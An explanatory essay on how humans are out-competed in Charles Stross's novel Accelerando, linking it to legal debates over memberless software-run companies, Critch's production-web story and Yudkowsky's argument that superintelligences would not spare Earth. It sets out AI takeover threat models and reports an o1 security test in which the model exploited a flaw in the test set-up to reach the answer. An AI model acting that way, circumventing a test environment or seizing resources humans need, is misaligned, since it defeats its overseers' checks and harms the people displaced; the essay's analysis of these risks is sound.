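# Economics 2.0 and the Vile Offspring: how humans are out-competed in Charles Stross's Accelerando

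## The novel and the ideas it assumes

Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005) is a science fiction novel about three generations of the Macx family, who live through a century in which computers and the minds running on them outgrow humanity. By the 2080s, such minds occupy most of the inner solar system. They descend from people and people's software, and the human characters insultingly call them the Vile Offspring. Economics 2.0 is Stross's name for the system that allocates resources in their world. It replaces the money, markets and contracts that humans use (Economics 1.0), and nobody whose mind still works like a human one can truly take part in it. The remaining humans gather at Saturn, and some of them later leave for other stars. The novel supports more than one explanation of why humans lose, and these explanations call for quite different remedies.

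The book began as nine stories in the American magazine *Asimov's Science Fiction*, from "Lobsters" in June 2001 to "Survivor" in late 2004. Ace Books published them together as a novel on 5 July 2005. The book's list of original publication dates gives October/November 2004 for "Elector", the eighth story, but Tangent Online's *Asimov's, September 2004* reviews it as part of the September issue, so the list is probably wrong. Stross has traced the idea for the book to his time as a programmer at a fast-growing company during the dot-com boom. In a comment under *Accelerando as a "Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff" Story*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, he says he wrote the book between 1998 and 2003. SFADB's *Charles Stross*, a page in a database of science fiction awards, records a Nebula nomination for "Lobsters" and an Arthur C. Clarke Award shortlisting for the novel, which also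 won the Locus Award in 2006.

A review at Fourmilab observes that the novel's origin as nine stories sometimes shows. The figures also don't always agree, even within one story. A bulletin in chapter 2 puts a critical threshold of computing power nearly eleven years away and the "singularity" (the point past which extrapolating progress stops making sense) later still, but then gives the time left before the "intelligence spike" in single digits. The dates and quantities are useful as a guide to the order of events and their rough scale.

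The LessWrong post recommends the novel as a worked-out picture of a world where many actors, none of them dominant, keep something like an economy going while technology advances beyond their control. Stross wasn't arguing for a political outcome, which counts in the book's favour, but he needed a story that humans could follow, which gave him a reason to keep humans around. Replying to the post, he called his story "a lot less optimistic" than the post had made it. In literary scholarship, *Speculations on the Future of Economic Models* (2021) reads the book as a speculation about where the youngest and now widespread economic system is heading, and not about older ones such as the command economy. That seems right about the book as a whole, though in chapter 2 the hero is working to make a swarm of private companies do a central planner's job.

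### Minds, matter and sunlight

In chapter 1, the first uploads, or minds copied into software, are those of spiny lobsters. The method maps one neuron's connections, replaces the neuron with electronics that give the same outputs, and repeats this for every neuron until the whole nervous system runs as a simulation. Cats are uploaded next, followed by people.

A faithful copy thinks as the original did, so an upload can still be an unmodified human, meaning a person whose mind works as a human mind does, with or without a body. Running as software does change the person's circumstances, because an operator can copy an upload or change how fast it runs. In the novel's 2050s, some uploads have barely lived past 2049 by their own reckoning, while others are exploring their thousandth millennium.

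A posthuman is a mind that descends from humans or their software and is no longer human in its abilities or make-up. Stross uses the term loosely, and one bulletin in the novel mentions "people, corporations, or other posthumans", which includes companies. Some characters are only partly posthuman, such as a teenager who has grown up with implants and does half her thinking on processors outside her skull.

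Computronium is matter rearranged to compute as efficiently as possible. A Matrioshka brain, named after Russian nesting dolls, is a set of nested computronium shells around a star. The innermost shell runs on starlight, and each shell beyond it runs on the waste heat of the one inside it. Building the shells takes a great deal of raw material, and planets are the most convenient source.

The story depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that demand for computation never runs out. If the minds around the sun ever had enough, they could leave the remaining planets alone. The character who first proposes taking the moon and Mars apart, in an Amsterdam bar, asserts this more than he argues for it: "If it isn't thinking, it isn't working." The second is that more hardware yields better minds, more or less without limit. A commenter under the LessWrong post contrasts this with Vernor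 Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, where, in the commenter's reading, superintelligence arrives when somebody runs a particular algorithm. In *Accelerando*, the sheer quantity of computing carries society past human understanding, so the minds in the story always have a reason to want the matter other people hold.

### From the 2010s to the other stars

Five characters matter for the economics.

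- Manfred Macx is an inventor who gives his ideas away and lives on the favours he gets in return.
- Amber, his daughter, founds a small state in orbit around Jupiter.
- Sirhan is Amber's son, and Saturn is his home when the story reaches him.
- Aineko is Manfred's robot cat and, behind the fur, an AI that grows far cleverer than its owners; Stross says that it is also the narrator.
- The Slug is an alien corporation in the shape of a giant slug, and something of a swindle.

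Chapter 1 must be set in the early 2010s, since Manfred remarks that the KGB, which lost its name in 1991, has been gone for more than twenty years. Software agents already run errands for him and do part of his thinking. Microsoft has been broken up, and its successor companies have automated their legal work. They create subsidiaries and swap ownership so fast that tax demands arrive at firms that no longer exist. Three years later Manfred has a network of more than sixteen thousand companies run by scripts. Uploaded lobsters have escaped from their laboratory and found work crewing a space factory. Just before the 2020s there are ten microprocessors for every person, and the number doubles every fourteen months.

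From chapter 2 onwards, Stross interrupts the plot with news bulletins, most of which date the action by decade. *Accelerando as a "Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff" Story* collects them in order. In the 2030s, human brains supply about 10²⁸ MIPS (millions of instructions per second) of the solar system's processing power and machines about 10³³. The number of processors doubles every twenty million seconds, or roughly eight months. Amber, in her early teens, runs away to Jupiter and sets off an automated expansion of factories on its moons that makes her powerful in her own right.

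In the 2040s, there is a land grab in the asteroid belt. On Earth, cheap anti-ageing drugs and a new theory of uncertainty ruin the insurance industry, and a deflationary spiral lasting almost fifty hours destroys much of the world's stock market as well. Amber sends an uploaded copy of herself, with dozens of others, to a brown dwarf (a failed star) three light years away, in a starship the size of a drinks can. Computing power has stalled at about a thousand MIPS per gram of the solar system's matter. Nearly all the remaining matter lies under the crusts of planets, so increasing computing power further requires taking a planet apart.

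By the 2050s, a consortium of energy brokers has broken up Mercury, the first planet to be dismantled, and Venus is an expanding cloud of debris. The bulletin for that decade blames humanity's loss of dominance on "an attack of self-aware corporations". Some ten billion humans are alive around the height of the change, and eight in ten of them take part, if only by surrounding their minds with software agents. Hundreds of millions give up their bodies. About two billion, mostly unmodified, stay out and can no longer tell what is happening overhead.

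When Chapter 6 opens, the starship's crew have been at the brown dwarf for eight years, and the lasers that drove their ship went dark without explanation five years earlier. They eventually get home with the Slug's help. By the time they arrive, in the 2070s, capitalism has collapsed along with the last global trading empire, run from Hong Kong, and Economics 2.0 has replaced it. The travellers take new bodies at Saturn, meet Sirhan, and discover that they are bankrupt.

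In the 2080s the Vile Offspring are closing in on Earth. A few million people already live at Saturn, on platforms under hydrogen balloons the size of continents, and most others who recognize the danger are trying to leave for somewhere similar. The bulletin gives the date as "singularity plus one gigasecond", or about thirty-two years after the singularity, which would put the singularity in the 2050s, the decade of the self-aware corporations. Stross adds that nobody is sure when it happened, or whether it did. Amber stands for election on a plan to leave the solar system and loses to the party that wants to stay. The lobsters then offer passage to those who want to go, and in the last chapter, centuries later, people are living in habitats around the same brown dwarf.

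### Some economics, with a bakery

The novel relies on the economic ideas of wages, rent and subsistence. A baker pays an assistant a wage for her work and pays a landlord rent. In the strict sense, rent is income from owning something that nobody can make more of, such as a plot on the high street. Sunlight close to the sun and, in the end, the matter in the planets are scarce in the same way. Subsistence is the income that just keeps a person alive. For an upload, it is the price of the power and hardware that keep it running.

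Comparative advantage explains why a baker hires an assistant even if he is better at every task. Suppose he can bake forty loaves in an hour or sweep the shop in that time, while his assistant bakes five loaves an hour and takes two hours to sweep. The shop loses forty loaves if he sweeps but only ten if she does, so it comes out thirty loaves ahead when she sweeps. Comparative advantage doesn't determine her wage, however. She and the baker can both gain from the arrangement even if her pay doesn't cover her rent.

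Transaction costs are what it takes to find the other party, agree on terms, check the work, and do something about it if the floor is still dirty. They reduce the baker's gain of thirty loaves. If explaining the job takes him an hour every time, he gives up forty loaves to gain thirty. He would do better to sweep the floor himself, so the assistant loses the job even though she sweeps as well as before.

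### Three routes of displacement

Humans in Stross's solar system could lose their place by force, by outbidding, or by exclusion from trade.

Force means that someone stronger takes the matter humans live on, even if humans legally own it. The bulletin for the 2050s in *Accelerando as a "Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff" Story* predicts that there will "probably be a war", because the minds in orbit want more matter and people in bodies make notoriously poor use of the silicon and rare elements on Earth.

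That last reason would also work in a story without a war. Suppose property rights hold and nobody breaks in. Posthumans get more out of every gram and watt than humans can, so they can pay more for matter and energy, and prices climb until a human wage no longer covers subsistence. This outbidding affects people very differently depending on what they own. Someone who owns a mountain could sell it and live well on the proceeds, but a tenant with only her labour to sell is in the same position as the baker's assistant whose rent goes up.

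Exclusion from trade means that humans cannot make worthwhile deals with the other side on any terms. In chapter 8, an orientation leaflet for new arrivals at Saturn describes Economics 2.0 as more efficient than the human system and therefore richer, but closed to anyone unwilling to undergo "dehumanizing cognitive surgery". It also advises them not to sign financial contracts with anyone who runs it. In the bakery example, this would mean that explaining the work to a human takes more effort than her help would save, or that she cannot follow the contract well enough to know what she is signing.

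Exclusion from trade with the Vile Offspring doesn't by itself take away what humans already have. They can still trade with one another, and at Saturn they do, in a society richer than any the new arrivals have heard of. But they lose the outside income that would have let them bid for matter and sunlight, and the Vile Offspring lose any reason they might have had to keep them alive as trading partners. Exclusion can therefore explain why humans are poor compared with their neighbours, but it takes force or outbidding to explain how they lose a planet.

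The remedies differ too. Humans facing force would need laws or weapons that still work on much cleverer opponents. Owning some of whatever is getting more expensive helps people who are being outbid. It does much less for people shut out of trade, because an asset they can't price, sell or defend in court is worth only what they can do with it themselves.

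## How self-owning companies take over the human economy

Software can't outbid anyone for a planet unless it can own things. A program and its earnings normally belong to its owner, but a company can hold property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. In *Accelerando*, software gets those powers by moving into companies. The process takes about forty years, from a tax dodge in the early 2010s to the "self-aware corporations" of the 2050s.

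### From tax dodge to legal body

In Accelerando, Microsoft's successors dodge tax through short-lived subsidiaries. Human shareholders still own everything and keep the money, and the same staff go on writing the same software in the same offices in Mumbai. Founding a subsidiary, floating it on the stock market and exchanging title are all ordinary legal acts. The US Justice Department is outraged, but the companies that owe the tax no longer exist.

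An AI that phones Manfred in the same chapter has no such protection. It says it is the former KGB and wants to defect. It taught itself English from children's television and is afraid of what the copyright holders might do. It points out that a human needn't worry that a cereal company will repossess his small intestine for digesting unlicensed food, but Manfred throws the phone into a canal.

Three years later Manfred has built what the caller needed, though for other reasons. Each of his sixteen thousand companies has three directors and is itself a director of three others. When a divorce lawyer rings about one of them, Manfred tells him that its president, secretary and chair are all companies, which own its shares in equal parts, and that its regulations are a computer program. Manfred is only a technical contractor. Some of the companies hold patents that he filed, and others just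 direct other companies. Together they calculate how to allocate resources, as a state planning ministry would, and he hopes to sell the system to the Italian Communist Party.

Nobody in the chapter finds a legal argument against these companies, so the lawyer's firm files large numbers of lawsuits instead. One of its interns thinks of automating the lawsuits as well. After six months without a suit, the network is getting one every sixteen seconds, including wrongful dismissal claims against companies that have no employees. Manfred reckons that a week of this would saturate every court in the United States.

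Manfred escapes by separating control from profit. A firm that belongs, through a shell company, to the party's pension trust buys a controlling interest in the company at the root of the network. Manfred's share of the profits goes to his wife, Pamela, as her divorce settlement. By then the network has grown to 1,048,575 companies, which pass the rights to a hoard of twentieth-century music among themselves so fast that each holds a song for about fifty milliseconds. They also grant every request to copy it, free of charge. Pamela therefore has a claim on profits that will probably never exist, and the gangsters who run the recording industry have to sue a million companies that keep passing the rights around. Stross writes at the start of the chapter that Manfred will "set the companies free", which slightly overstates their independence, since a pension trust owns the root and a human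 being manages it.

Gianni Vittoria, an Italian ex-minister and former professor of Marxist economics, thinks it good that the companies need no people. But he tells Manfred that they mustn't direct people either, or people will be slaves to an abstract machine. Manfred answers that the market is already an abstract machine, and a lousy one. Gianni also suggests that a network of companies can provide the defence against legal threats that working AIs and uploads will need, and this use matters most for the rest of the book.

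By chapter 6 this is routine. "We give our AIs corporations to make them legal entities," Amber remarks. Companies can also have claims on people. At eleven, Amber leaves for Jupiter several million euros in debt to a "self-propelled options web that owns her", while her father's shell companies keep her out of her mother's reach. These arrangements give the AIs legal standing and a runaway child a kind of freedom, so neither has any reason to object.

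Amber could have objected later, as queen of her own small state. Her court hears a case against a half-sentient corporate pyramid scheme bent on converting every other mind near Jupiter, and she has designed her legal system to make corporate litigation painful. Yet she also finds such companies useful. The Slug, which is hiding from its creditors, asks whether self-owning companies can sign contracts. Pierre, Amber's partner and shipmate, offers it a jurisdiction where Amber can change company law to suit it.

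In the bulletin for the 2050s, Stross traces the "attack of self-aware corporations" to a collision between international business law and brain-like computing, but he gives no example of an attack. He leaves readers to work out how legal bodies for AIs led to human obsolescence. Compound growth could explain much of it. A company without owners pays no dividends, so it can reinvest everything it earns. Suppose it earns 5% a year, while a family earns the same 5% and spends half. After a century the company's capital has grown about 130-fold and the family's about twelvefold, even if the company does nothing hostile. The family could keep up only by spending nothing, which it can't do because it has to buy food.

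### The alien bank

Amber's crew find what may be a later stage of the same process. On the far side of the wormhole is a Matrioshka brain with four hundred times the mass of the Earth. Its builders have gone, and only companies and parasites still live there, competing for bandwidth and matter. The companies use minds from elsewhere as money, and one company banks Amber when she arrives, as backing for options trades in "human species futures". The company's envoy tells her that individuality makes a capitalist economy less efficient.

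She escapes by passing forged currency. Her crew build a simulated Iranian city full of hollow figures, let a band of parasites move into them, and sell the result as a nation of millions. The company accepts it without checking and opens the way home, which suggests that the company is not a mind far beyond human understanding.

On the return journey, Amber says that companies that have taken over swarm mindlessly like bacteria and trade money the way bacteria trade genes. This doesn't fit well with the "self-aware" corporations back home, and it makes the warning more worrying because, if she is right, companies don't have to be conscious, or even very bright, to displace the people who made them.

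In Amber's theory, algorithms that allocate scarce resources eventually become complex enough to reallocate anyone who doesn't get out of the way. The builders were a stage in the evolution of companies. Pierre's version is more like a debt crisis. A young civilization connects to the galactic network, borrows to buy luxuries, and pays with its capital until it is selling the minds that built it. Eventually only companies remain, "looking for someone to own". A law against theft would not protect Pierre's builders, because they sell their resources willingly rather than having companies take them, as in Amber's theory. Amber also wonders whether some early corporate predator built the wormhole network as a trap for newcomers.

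Pierre calls this "idle speculation", and Amber replies only that they can't ignore it. Su Ang, a crewmate, offers the more mundane explanation that the builders grew too big to travel and died out, as overspecialized organisms tend to. The crew have no record of the collapse, and the ruins would look the same if the companies had merely survived it.

As a precaution, the humans who settle at Saturn make it illegal to form a limited liability company, whose owners don't have to pay its debts with their own money.

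### Companies without people in real law

Manfred's network first appeared in print in 2001. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued that American law might already allow something similar. A limited liability company (LLC) is owned by its members and runs on a private contract between them, the operating agreement. Under a model statute that several states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after ninety consecutive days without a member, but the ninety-day rule isn't on the statute's list of rules that the agreement cannot change. A founder could therefore override the rule in the agreement and then leave the company without any members.

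Bayern credits the legal scholar Meir Dan-Cohen with an earlier, 1986 version in which a company buys back all its own shares. Bitcoin made the idea more practical because a program could then hold and spend money without a bank checking who owned the money.

The principle behind this, which Bayern (2016) states in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*, is that an enforceable agreement can give legal effect to whatever state a program is in. If the agreement commits the company to buy whenever the program outputs "buy", the program is making the company's decisions. In chapter 2, Manfred rants about much the same idea, the "Turing-completeness" of company law, meaning its ability to express any computation.

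Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, gives the procedure:

1. A founder creates an LLC with herself as its only member.
2. She has it adopt an operating agreement that binds it to do what the software decides.
3. She transfers the software's hardware, and any rights in the code, to the LLC.
4. She resigns.

If a court insists that an LLC must have members, she can create two LLCs, make each a member of the other, and resign from both. This is a small version of Manfred's arrangement. American corporation statutes bar shares held in this kind of loop from voting, but LLC statutes typically have no such rule. She could also keep human members and make them powerless. Bayern imagines an LLC with a thousand strangers as members, where any change needs 990 votes and twenty members are paid to vote no.

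Matt Scherer objects to the founder's exit. New York's statute defines an LLC as an organization of "one or more persons", so Scherer thinks that an LLC without members is no longer an LLC, and that courts would reject any other reading as absurd. Bayern replies that a definition doesn't override a statute's operative provisions. He also points out that Virginia lets people form an LLC with no members and sets no default time limit for finding some.

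He also asks what a court would do in practice. Suppose a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000, and the neighbours find out eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000. It is hard to see how this has wronged them, or who should get the house if a judge dissolves the company. Bayern seems to have the stronger argument about the statutes, though this is his own account of the debate. He can only predict how judges would react, and he accepts that some questions can't be answered until such companies exist.

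Scherer's objection would keep these companies out only if it held in nearly every jurisdiction. American courts judge a company's internal arrangements by the law of the state where it was formed, so, as Bayern (2019) wrote on the University of Oxford's law blog, a company that is legal in one jurisdiction can probably operate in others. In Cambridge University Press's *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of Autonomous Organizations* (2021), he says regulators would find it very hard to prevent such companies even if they wanted to. In the novel, Amber's kingdom is the permissive jurisdiction. The same reasoning suggests Saturn's ban would protect its people only as long as they also refused to recognize companies from elsewhere.

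Lynn LoPucki, a law professor at UCLA, agrees that the law is this permissive and is alarmed by it. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), he argues that governments, especially in the United States, can't find out who controls the companies they register, so they can't tell which ones have no human in control. He thinks the problem is virtually impossible to regulate because jurisdictions compete for registrations and companies can move easily. He writes that human survival may depend on rejecting Bayern's premises. In an April 2018 article with the same title in a legal newspaper, LoPucki also wrote that legal scholars agree anyone may lawfully put an algorithm in control of a company. This claim is weaker than Bayern's, because a company controlled by an algorithm can still have human owners who might step in.

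Boing Boing's *What happens if you give an AI control over a corporation?* (2018) replied sceptically that ordinary corporations already do much of what LoPucki fears from algorithmic ones. That is fair about greed and lobbying, but a judge can send a director to prison, and a company without people has nobody to imprison. Bayern answers such worries by arguing that the state can still regulate, sue or dissolve the company, and that the law should deal with actual harm rather than the missing members. This works if the company and its assets stay put long enough for a court to reach them, but in *Accelerando* Manfred's songs change hands twenty times a second.

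The question was still open in 2026. Brensing (2026), who wants legal personhood for AI, proposes to reach it through company law and reports that a pilot with limited companies in the EU is under development. He describes the pilot as an initial test of whether the idea is legally and practically feasible. In July, Florida State's College of Law announced a new article by Bayern on the subject, "Autonomous Organizations and the Decline of Anthropocentric Law" (*Professor Shawn Bayern*, 2026).

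Bayern's case makes the middle of Stross's story fairly plausible, since a founder with a good lawyer might be able to give software a legal entity to act through today. It supports the ending much less. Bayern's own examples include a broker of cloud storage and a network of vending machines that might undercut its rivals because it has no owners to pay. To take over an economy, the software would also have to be better at business than people are.

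### Automated firms that serve one another

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, a 2021 story by the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch, describes how better software could have this effect even if every company kept its human shareholders. In the story, firms buy software to assist their managers and later to replace them, because firms that hold back lose business. The most automated firms find it quickest to deal with one another. Before long they can supply each other with materials, buildings, power and machines, and need nothing from anyone else. Critch calls this network the production web. People benefit for years because goods are cheap, and it becomes hard to argue that the firms are doing any harm. Eventually the firms use up things that humans need and machines don't, such as drinkable water and oxygen.

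Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that the trouble in this story starts with each firm's software not doing what its owners want. If every firm's AI served its shareholders, they could ask it where the web was heading and use it to negotiate a way out. On this view, competition between firms is dangerous mainly because the individual systems are already faulty.

Stross and Critch both assume that competition rewards speed, that automated firms can live off trade with one another, that officials can't follow what the firms are doing, and that no single villain has to plan the result. The novel's outcome is milder, because humans survive at Saturn and beyond.

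It is harsher about ownership, and this weakens Christiano's reply. He relies on owners who can tell the software what they want, but a company without members has no owners, only the instructions its founder left when she resigned. This turns out well for the music, because Manfred wanted the companies to give it away and they do. But a company instructed to trade at a profit would keep doing so long after its founder had come to regret those instructions. Lawyers call this dead-hand control, and Bayern lists it among the possible objections to his own scheme.

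## How humans lose the inner planets and live on at the edge

In *Accelerando*, a company that owns itself still needs hardware to run on. By the 2040s, machinery and debris surround the average asteroid, and Greenpeace has sent squatters to occupy Eros and Juno. But asteroids contain very little rock compared with planets, and over the next forty years the minds in orbit take the inner planets and most of the sunlight. The humans who can leave head for Saturn.

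### The order in which the planets go

Mercury is the first planet to be dismantled. Stross doesn't explain the choice, but a small planet with weak gravity and fierce sunlight is probably the easiest to take apart. On Venus, machines wind superconducting loops around the equator to make the planet spin faster, because a planet that spins fast enough throws off its surface.

The new computers hide the sun from almost every direction, but they leave a narrow belt open in the plane where the planets orbit, so sunlight still reaches Earth unchanged. In a later bulletin, Earth is moving through "a dusty tunnel in space". The computers may leave this gap because the machines working on Venus also need the light, rather than out of kindness to Earth.

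In the 2070s Mars and the moon are breaking up too. Earth survives "like a picturesque historic building stranded in an industrial park", and most of the solar system's roughly eleven billion people still live near it. The gas giants will last much longer, because lifting Jupiter's mass into orbit would take centuries even with the sun's whole output.

By the 2080s the half-built Matrioshka brain is darkening Earth's sky, and plants are dying in huge numbers. Its shells absorb visible light and re-emit the energy as heat, which plants can't use for photosynthesis, so Earth could stay fairly warm while its food chain failed.

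Space elevators around the equator now lift material off Earth and throw it toward what Stross calls the "wildlife preserves" of the outer system. Buildings go as well as people. The Boston Museum of Science reached Saturn intact, and the Louvre is on its way to Pluto. Machines at Saturn rebuilt Brussels from transmitted data, except for the Atomium, whose original metal was shipped at enormous expense. The rest of Earth's surface is due to follow, and then the Vile Offspring will take the planet underneath. By the last chapter they have done so.

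### Who owned Earth?

*Accelerando* features many lawyers but says little about who owned the planets. Brokers normally buy things before selling them, but no seller appears when the energy brokers break up Mercury. Perhaps nobody had a claim to it. Earth, however, had governments and billions of inhabitants, many of whom must have owned some of it, yet nobody in the story sells it, receives compensation for it or goes to court over it.

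Humans do go to court over smaller things. When Amber comes home in chapter 7, her son Sirhan is suing her for child support. The debt belongs to another copy of her, who stayed behind and had him, and it has been accruing compound interest for about twenty-eight years. Other creditors send armed bailiffs to Saturn. Debt law has evidently survived the end of capitalism, so a lack of courts and contracts doesn't explain the silence about Earth.

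The novel gives a few hints about how humans lose the inner planets. The leaflet for new arrivals at Saturn lists buying title to planets among things that are legal but stupid, next to giving your bank details to the son of the Nigerian Minister of Finance. So people do offer planets for sale, though perhaps not planets they own. The Vile Offspring deport the simulated dead from the inner system by order, with no sign of a bargain. One passage includes the landmasses of vanished nations in the construction project in orbit, although Earth is still intact elsewhere in the same chapter.

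Amber's kingdom near Jupiter fails because of worsening terms of trade, not theft. It imports brainpower and pays for it with energy drawn from the orbital motion of a small moon. When its neighbours switch to Economics 2.0, Amber and her husband, Sadeq, are late to join. Brainpower becomes expensive, and they have to sell the moon's energy at close to a loss. They have their son, Sirhan, partly to add to the dwindling population. Eventually everyone leaves, and the empty habitat sinks into Jupiter.

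Earth's owners could have lost their property in much the same way, through sales that each looked sensible at the time. Others could also have taken it without asking and built elevators on it. The novel is compatible with either, and it is also unclear whether there was a war.

### The price of Earth's sunlight

Leaving Earth its sunlight would use very little of the sun's output. Seen from the sun, Earth is a disc with a radius (R) of about 6,400 kilometres at a distance (d) of 150 million kilometres. Its share of the sunlight is the area of that disc divided by the area of a sphere with radius d, or πR²/4πd². That comes to 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, about one part in 2.2 billion.

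Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, uses this figure to argue against the common claim that superintelligent AIs would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Yudkowsky, an AI researcher known for warning that such systems would kill everyone, compares them to Bernard Arnault. The same share of Arnault's $170 billion fortune was $77.18, and he won't send you that much just because he would hardly notice it.

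Yudkowsky compares humans trying to buy the sunlight to someone trying to sell Arnault an Oreo cookie for $77. Even if the cookie would give him that much pleasure, he won't pay $77 if he can buy one for less elsewhere. Comparative advantage doesn't help humans either. The baker gains from his slower assistant's work, but if he owned the room she sleeps in and could earn more by putting an oven there, he would want the oven. Yudkowsky's own examples are the horses that went to glue factories after cars arrived, and the Native Americans, whose labour wasn't necessarily worth more to Europeans than their land.

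The argument also depends on at least one superintelligence wanting all the sunlight. Stross assumes this in the novel, but Yudkowsky argues that a company whose AI was content with one solar panel in the woods would be disappointed and build another AI. He also thinks that training AIs on harder and harder problems makes them more tenacious. His example is a 2024 security test in which OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a server that had failed to start. The model found a second fault in the test set-up and used it to start a new copy of the server, which returned the answer.

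This is better evidence that an AI would persist at a task than that it would want the energy of a whole star. Yudkowsky's deeper argument is that an AI with many different goals would probably have at least one that it could always achieve slightly better with more energy. He only needs one such AI to exist, which makes the premise easier to accept.

Sunlight is also the smallest loss involved in sparing Earth. Machines near the sun orbit faster than Earth does, so they can't easily keep a small hole lined up with it. Leaving a strip clear all the way round would be simpler, and they do this at first in the novel. If the sun were a point, a strip as wide as Earth would let through about one part in 23,500 of its light. The same share of Arnault's money is $7.2 million. Shells farther out could also catch most of the light that missed Earth.

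Earth's matter is worth far more to a builder of computers. Earth weighs about as much as Mercury, Venus, Mars and the moon combined, so minds that had already used up those four would give up half the rock inside the asteroid belt by sparing Earth. Dismantling the gas giants would take them thousands of years. Asking them to spare Earth would be more like asking Arnault for half the money he can get this century.

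Sparing humans may also be a security risk. *But why would the AI kill us?*, a LessWrong essay, points out that surviving humans might build a rival superintelligence, and that taking them apart would be easier than watching them closely enough to prevent it. Stross's humans do turn out to be dangerous. When bailiffs come to Saturn for Aineko, Amber's mother Pamela dies giving them the Slug in Aineko's old cat body. The Slug, a kind of living pyramid scheme, gets loose in the inner system's markets and starts an arms race that is making Economics 2.0 obsolete by the 2080s.

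The best reply to Yudkowsky starts from his concession that Arnault could easily spend $77 on a cookie "if he wanted to". Whether he does depends almost entirely on whether he wants to. Sparing people would take so little of a superintelligence's resources that it would hardly have to care about them at all to do it. Humanity also differs from the billions of other things that $77 could buy, because there is only one Earth. Minds that grew out of human brains or human writing might well keep some faint concern for the people there.

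But a mind with a faint concern for humanity could satisfy that concern by moving people to a place it has less use for. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that falls on Earth. Copying Brussels to Saturn and then using the ground beneath the original city is something such a mind might do.

An interest in people also doesn't guarantee concern for their welfare. The Vile Offspring are fascinated by human experience and use a great deal of computing to simulate people who have died, while the plants that humans need for food run out of light.

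### Free housing at Saturn

Humans can settle Saturn because nobody else is competing for it yet. Stross remarks that without them the planet would be useless except as a store of fusion fuel for the distant future. They live in the upper atmosphere, where gravity is only a little stronger than on Earth, on platforms inside diamond bubbles that hang from bags of hot hydrogen. Each bubble takes months to grow, but their number increases exponentially, and together they could eventually provide nearly a hundred times Earth's surface area.

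People get food, water, air, power, housing, plain clothes and monster trucks for free in return for obeying the law. They still need money for other things, such as fashionable or copyrighted designs. They also have to pay for a new body after an incurable injury, unless they were murdered, in which case the murderer has to pay.

According to the arrival leaflet, newcomers very probably have no skills that anyone will pay for, but guilds and cooperatives offer training and loans. Some paid work survives, though copies of one person can fill several jobs. Amber buys her campaign wardrobe from a shop whose three human assistants all seem to be copies of the same person, who has excellent taste.

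The basics are free at Saturn, so nobody has to earn a subsistence wage, but people depend on whoever keeps the city running. Charities provide bodies for many of the newcomers, and Aineko, who is far cleverer than any human, has taken over the administration from less capable software. People live well because one powerful mind has chosen to associate with them, which is Yudkowsky's "if he wanted to" in practice. Stross warns in his comment under *Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story* that Aineko is not benevolent.

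Saturn is rich enough to give people food and houses, but the leaflet calls it "a poverty-stricken backwater compared to its neighbors". This relative poverty matters because people may also need to escape, and all of Saturn together can't supply the energy for a fast starship big enough to carry everyone, even as uploads.

### A thousand new voters a day

Meanwhile the Vile Offspring keep sending Saturn resimulated people, who are new minds made from the records of dead ones. The settlers believe that the Vile Offspring start with a dead person's writings, add a genome estimated from relatives' descendants, and infer a mind consistent with both. After simulating this mind's life, they transmit it to Saturn. One arrival is a long-winded pulp writer from Rhode Island called Howard, evidently H. P. Lovecraft. A resimulated person may take the original's name but has no claim to the original's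 property.

When Amber begins her campaign for the assembly, about a thousand immigrants are arriving each day. Before the vote, the resimulated alone are arriving at one a second, or 86,400 a day, which would double Saturn's population of six million in ten weeks. The settlers check each of them for hidden tampering, but another increase of the same size would make these checks impossible.

Storing the newcomers as data would be safer, but Amber objects that the next step would be to deny them the vote. She adds that Saturn's whole political order rests on the idea that less able minds deserve consideration. The settlers can hardly abandon that idea, since they are the less able minds in their part of the universe.

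The novel never explains why the Vile Offspring do this. The leaflet's suggestions include historical research, entertainment, revenge and economic forgery, and one of Amber's campaigners suspects an attempt to rig the election. Amber's circle comes to fear that the newcomers work like antibodies, which a body produces without deciding to. In the same comment, Stross calls them a denial-of-service attack on humanity, meaning a flood of requests that overwhelms a system. The newcomers strain the settlement whether or not anyone intends it.

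The election is about how to escape the Vile Offspring. Amber's party, the accelerationistas, wants to declare a state of emergency and put everything into a starship. She thinks they have about thirty-two years at most. Her opponents want to stay until the Vile Offspring come for Saturn, then retreat in stages to the icy bodies beyond Neptune. Amber worries that both parties are arguing about how far to run without considering what else they could do.

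Her father, Manfred, doubts both plans. He thinks colonists would take the seeds of another singularity with them and be back where they started within a couple of billion seconds, or about sixty years. If they got rid of whatever makes people build such things, he says, they would stop being human. He also doubts democracy, because the assumption that everyone is equally important now seems "frighteningly obsolescent" to him.

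Amber campaigns for about three minutes, using some six million copies of herself. She loses, but the people who want to leave have another way out. Decades earlier, Manfred helped the uploaded lobsters get a home of their own. One of them, Something Blue, is now a starship three kilometres long that can reach a tenth of the speed of light. The lobsters have also brought back a seed of the alien router network, the system of wormholes that Amber once travelled through. People can leave as stored data and get new bodies when they arrive.

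In return, the lobsters want human explorers to map the places on the network, to give them a human baseline to compare things with. So people at the edge still have something to sell, at least to first-generation uploads who owe them a favour, though not to the Vile Offspring.

Centuries later, people have strip-mined the planets around the brown dwarf and rearranged its moons to make room for themselves, much as the Vile Offspring did around the sun. Stross has since said that the survivors in the last chapter, who appear to have escaped, are simulations that Aineko is running for its own reasons.

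### Why the fast minds stay home

The Vile Offspring are already at work on Jupiter's moons, and the settlers expect them to reach Saturn eventually. Other stars should be safer because, as Amber explains, anyone who leaves the centre suffers from delay and a lack of bandwidth, the amount of data a connection can carry. To a mind that thinks a million times faster than a human, a one-year voyage feels like a million years. The connection home is also poor. As Amber's ship approaches Saturn, the people there are sending it plain text at 1,200 baud, the speed of an early home modem.

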